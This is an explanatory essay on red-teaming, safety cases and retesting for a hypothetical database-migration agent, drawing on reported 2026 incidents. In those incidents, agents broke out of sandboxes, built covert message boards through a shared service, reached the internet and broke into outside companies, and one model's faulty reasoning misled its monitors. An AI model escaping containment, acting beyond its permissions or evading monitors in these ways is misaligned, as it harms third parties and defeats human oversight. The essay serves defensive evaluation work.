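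Live monitoring shows how the real agent behaves on real tasks, which short tests don't. But it can't replace the adversarial test for the customer records, because the first failure it detects might be a leak that nobody can undo. The company has good reason to assume the worst about the agent's intentions when the harm would be irreversible, but it could reasonably give a well-behaved model more freedom, and monitor it, where it can reverse a mistake such as a damaged test table.

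### Whether sandboxing is enough

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes an incident in which both the sandbox and the people who were supposed to respond failed. Green is a cryptographer who says he is mostly trying to referee arguments made by others. By his account, OpenAI's agents began looking for a way onto the internet around April 2026 and had found one by late May. He says an OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May and did nothing, and the company acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed a service. By 19 July, the agents had administrator access to a research cluster.

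Anthropic responded to its own incidents by adding layers of protection. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes moving high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and using unreleased models to attack the software that separates its virtual machines. A classifier also looks for attempts to cross a boundary. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find models exploiting configuration mistakes, though none of these compromised anything beyond the sandbox.

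Layers of this kind address the failures Green describes well, since an automatic block doesn't depend on somebody reading an alert in May. Using them also implies that a sandbox alone isn't enough. Whether all the layers together are enough still depends on the attacker, and Anthropic can test them only with the models it has. AISI expects that sandboxing and monitoring could both become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

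The protection gained by keeping the target out of the sandbox depends much less on the attacker's skill. If the test database contains only invented customers, even a far more capable agent would have to find a route to the real records elsewhere in the company's systems.

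## From a passed test to a decision to run the agent

Suppose the red team has attacked the migration agent's limits for six weeks, and 300 runs have ended without a leak. Someone at the company still has to decide whether the agent should start work on Monday. The results come from tests of a different agent last month, so the company needs an argument for why they apply to Monday's run.

### A safety case for the migration agent

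Engineers in dangerous industries write such arguments down as safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and tall buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), among the first works to apply the practice to advanced AI, argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

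For the migration agent, four claims have to hold before a clean test can support a decision to run it:

1. The forbidden outcomes are the right ones.
2. The test agent was at least as strong an attacker as the real agent could be.
3. The limits in force are the limits the red team tested.
4. The result still applies to the current model and configuration.

The third claim can be false on the day of the test if a limit the company thinks is working has never worked on the live system. The fourth becomes false later, when something changes.

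| Claim | What the adversarial test contributes | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Right forbidden outcomes | Very little, since it scores only the harms the testers chose | A review of everyone the agent could harm, and records of past incidents |
| Strong enough test agent | Some evidence, from planted faults and comparisons between attackers | Separate measurements of the real model's abilities |
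| Limits in force are those tested | Very little, unless the test ran on the live system | Direct checks of the live system |
| Result still applies | Nothing about changes after the test | A log of changes, and new tests |

The company needs all four claims to be true. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

More runs wouldn't reveal a mistake in the first claim, because the testers don't score harms they left off the list. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind. Anthropic's models broke into real companies during hacking exercises, which may look low-risk because everything inside them is fictional. Anthropic now says that a capable agent can be a substantial threat even in an environment that contains nothing sensitive. Using invented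 customers in the test database would protect the migration company's records but not a supplier that the agent attacked from the company's network, so the company should probably add such attacks to its list of harms.

### Limits that were not in force

Several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on the third claim. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had cut off their direct access to the internet and their contact with each other, but they could still use a shared internal service that supplied software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned this service into a message board and a route to the internet. After an outage on 4 July, security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but the people leading that response didn't know about the message board. OpenAI resumed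 the evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access again.

The agents exploited unknown software flaws, so the incident is partly a case of limits that were in force but too weak. The third claim failed more clearly in the evaluations that the security company Irregular ran for several AI developers, in which the instructions wrongly told agents that they had no internet access. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The earliest of these runs was in January, and Anthropic discovered the problem in July. By then, the two affected organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins either. A red team that attacked a correctly configured copy of this environment could truthfully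 have reported that the isolation held.

OpenAI's incident on 20 September, which led to the 11-day pause in training, also involved a configuration mistake. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the model got limited internet access through a flaw in the network filter. The automatic shutdown also failed, so two limits that OpenAI was relying on didn't work. This happened two months after the Hugging Face incident had led OpenAI to strengthen its systems.

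Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began would have helped. The migration company could do this before each migration with a short program that runs inside the agent's sandbox and uses the agent's own credentials. The program would try to reach an outside address, read the live customer table and spend more than the cap, then trigger a stop to see whether it works. It wouldn't find a route that takes skill to exploit, but exploiting the open connection at Irregular required no skill.

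This start-up check could be worth more than a much larger adversarial test. Suppose 300 clean runs give an upper bound of 1% on an attack's success rate, but in 5% of migrations some limit isn't working and an attack always succeeds. The overall upper bound is then 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Raising the number of clean runs to 2,995 would cost about $4 million more and lower the overall bound only to 5.1%. With the original 300 runs, a start-up check that caught nine in ten of the faulty set-ups would lower it to 1.5% at very little cost.

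### Events too rare for a test to find

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began to review its own hacking evaluations. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs came from one exercise and attacked the same company, so they count as one incident.

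A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance, or (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰, of missing events that rare. The chance rises to about 98% if each incident counts as a single run, which is arguably fairer because the four runs of the same exercise shared a cause and so weren't independent. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event, testers would need about 70,000 runs at the first rate and 141,000 at the second.

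But the average rate doesn't show how likely the behaviour was under particular conditions. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with a faulty set-up and no solution within the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the incidents, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. At that rate, two runs have a 96% chance of revealing the problem, while 1,000 runs at the average rate have about a 4% chance. Anthropic designed the simulation with hindsight, and its pre-release tests had never combined these conditions. Still, the result suggests that testers should spend more effort on varying the conditions than on repeating the same tests.

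Reviewing old runs can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. This search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

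### Layers that fail together

Developers usually respond to such incidents by adding layers, so that if one fails, another may still hold. Suppose the migration agent has to get past the permission rules, a check on outgoing data and a human approval, and each fails in 10% of attacks. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail in the same attack, but only if the layers fail independently.

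If a shared fault disables all three layers 5% of the time, the combined failure rate can't be lower than 5%. More exactly,

*P*(all three fail) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*³,

where *s* is how often the shared fault is present and *q* is each layer's failure rate when it is absent. For each layer to fail 10% of the time overall, *q* has to be about 5.3%, and the formula gives 5.01%. That is 50 times the figure from multiplication. A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the rate at about 5%, while halving the frequency of the shared fault would roughly halve it.

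Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At OpenAI, the shared software service undermined the agents' isolation from both the internet and each other. At Irregular, one supplier's mistakes affected several developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the result as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures.

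A model's reasoning can also be a common cause of failure. Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that the systems it was attacking were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. New monitors that read models' reasoning missed this incident when Anthropic tried them out, because the reasoning misled them too. The same error would therefore have defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor meant to back it up. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors, however, caught the behaviour reliably.

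The migration company's harness counts the spending, applies the permission rules and sends requests for approval, so a bug in one update could disable all three limits. The company could reduce this risk by enforcing some limits elsewhere, such as in the database's own access rules or through a $2,000 limit on the payment card. OpenAI made a similar change after July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, the access that accounts hold permanently.

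Testers can look for common causes of failure by recording every layer's decision in each run, even after an earlier layer has stopped the attack. In 300 simulated runs with the failure rates above, any two layers would both fail in about 3 runs if they were independent and in about 16 if they had the shared fault. This method works only if the fault is present in some test runs. If it exists on the live system but not in the test copy, the layers will look independent.

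### OpenAI's requirements

On 29 September 2026, nine days after its model reached the outside chatbot, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They also recommend tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and setting thresholds above which training can't proceed.

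IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a process in which developers would write the safety case before training begins and several senior managers would review it, each able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the training would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

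The migration company could easily adopt the veto. It is most useful if the people who hold it have different information. Three managers who read the same test report will share its errors, so perhaps one of them should be from the team that runs the live database and know things the report leaves out.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the guidelines didn't cover using a model inside or outside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the measures would be enough but thought adopting them fully would greatly improve on current practice.

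In November, OpenAI described a process that does cover deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. As a model gains access to more of the internet, the company's chat system and code, OpenAI relies more on alignment and controls built into the products. A test of the training sandbox is therefore weak evidence about internal deployment, where different limits apply.

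A review process is more credible if it sometimes leads to a rejection. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it deceived users more often than GPT-6 Astra and proceeded without permission. That is one case, and OpenAI has not published how many models its reviews have approved or rejected.

### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have borrowed the name of the safety case without the methods that made it useful. In established industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They identify hazards first, decide how much risk is acceptable, and record how each design choice reduces the risk. AI safety cases have mostly been arguments that a finished model is safe to deploy because testing revealed no problems. Feakins and colleagues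 contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not just because they don't crash when tested.

They also find faults in particular arguments. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument that the evidence is sufficient. Another proposal would turn safety cases into fixed standards, although a safety case is meant to fit its argument to the circumstances. More fundamentally, they argue that papers on AI safety cases cite the record of other industries as a reason to use them, and that this reason disappears if those industries' methods don't carry over to AI.

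Ryan Greenblatt, who led the 2023 work on AI control, makes a different criticism. He thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development. They think his complaint resembles an old worry among safety engineers about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

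OpenAI's guidelines suggest a reply to this paper, although they weren't written as one. They say that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. Feakins and colleagues accept that AI is novel but think that the established lessons still apply. OpenAI's staged reviews begin before deployment, which meets part of their objection. But Feakins and colleagues are also wary of splitting one safety case into separate parts for different stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

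OpenAI's reply is fairly strong for the model, because nobody can yet inspect a model and show that it will never pursue a harmful aim, the way an engineer can explain why a wing will carry a load. The reply is much weaker for budget caps, permissions and approval rules, which are ordinary software and procedures that established methods already cover. The four claims for the migration agent are open to the same criticism, because they start from a finished test. The company would have a better safety case if it had listed the hazards before it designed the limits. It might then have kept real customers' data out of the test database.

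### When to test again

The fourth claim needs a list of changes that would invalidate a test, and the company should write it before the agent starts. Otherwise, people under pressure to finish the migration will have to judge whether each change matters.

| What has changed | Minimum test before the agent continues |
|---|---|
| A new model, more training or a much larger budget | A full adversarial test |
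| A new tool, connected service or set of credentials | New attacks through that route, and the best earlier attacks |
| A repair or an edit to the permission rules | The start-up check, the best earlier attacks and new attacks on the changed part |
| Different reviewers, or more agents for each reviewer | A new test of the checkpoints |
| Longer or harder tasks | New runs on tasks of that kind |
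| An unexplained alert, or an incident at another company | A search of past runs, then tests based on what it finds |

Repeating the ten best earlier attacks once each would cost about $15,000, compared with $450,000 for 300 new runs. This is a good way to check whether a change has reintroduced an old vulnerability. But if all ten attacks fail, the company has learned little about new vulnerabilities, so the larger changes call for new attacks.

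A change in the tasks can make a passed test less informative. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents seem to look for forbidden routes when the permitted ones fail, so a test on easy migrations is weak evidence of how the agent will behave on one it can't complete. The company should include a few impossible tasks in the test and give the agent a clear way to report that it is stuck.

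Surprising behaviour in ordinary use should also trigger a new test. When OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't covered, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and then restored limited access. Anthropic's review shows the value of responding to another organisation's incident. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review began, as soon as it saw signs of trouble, and found its first three incidents by the next day.

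Some developers use fixed dates or capability levels instead. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. A six-monthly review is too infrequent on its own, since the faulty evaluations at Irregular went undetected for about that long.

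In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies have to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that OpenAI would base the levels on several evaluations, mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. An agent could therefore become much better at getting past its limits without reaching the next level. For the migration company, any change of model is a simpler trigger and harder to argue about.

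### What the record should contain

The company needs an exact record of what it tested so that it can notice changes. The record should include the blue team's description of the limits; the versions of the model, harness and monitors; every connected service and the credentials it holds; and how many people reviewed the agent's work and at what hours. A program can compare most of this with the live system before each migration and block the migration if anything differs.

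Matching settings show only what the company intended, so the record should also include the results of the start-up check in every run, such as whether the sandbox could reach an outside address. With such a record, Anthropic could have looked up which runs had an open connection, instead of searching through 141,006 transcripts and missing some of the relevant ones.

The company should also keep full transcripts where neither the agent nor the staff can alter them. OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage, which also guards against accidental edits during an investigation. They recommend tracking where a model's output goes as well, so that a developer can undo its effects if the model turns out to be misaligned. If the migration company discovers in March that its agent misbehaved in January, it will need to find every piece of code the agent wrote and every system that runs it.

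### Who should run the test

The engineers who built the limits know them best and can attack them quickly. But they may still hold the assumptions that created a weakness, and they often want the project to go ahead. Outsiders are less likely to have either problem, though they need a lot of access to do the work well.

Arrangements with outside reviewers vary widely. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much shorter exercise, in which three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic has agreed to give METR eight weeks to review Anthropic's own incidents, with a possible extension, and to let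 employees share confidential information.

According to both METR reports, the developers removed no information that mattered to the conclusions, with a few noted exceptions. These disclosures are useful, but a developer that controls access can still decline to invite a critical reviewer back. Reviewers who depend on that access therefore have a reason to soften their criticism, even if nobody edits their report.

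Checking that reported weaknesses have been fixed matters as much as giving reviewers access. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards that METR and Redwood Research reported in October 2026, but according to The Straits Times, the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Independent testers can also make mistakes. A misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside tester, exposed real companies to attack. After that incident and a separate one at UK AISI, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets conditions for stopping. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet conditions before they test unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards.

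The migration company could let its own engineers attack first and fix what they find, then hire an outside team for the final test. A manager who gains nothing from the launch should choose that team and agree in advance on a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The contract should let the outsiders choose their own strategies, inspect the live system, and return to check the last repair. They should send their report directly to everyone who can veto the migration, so the engineers who built the limits can't soften it first.
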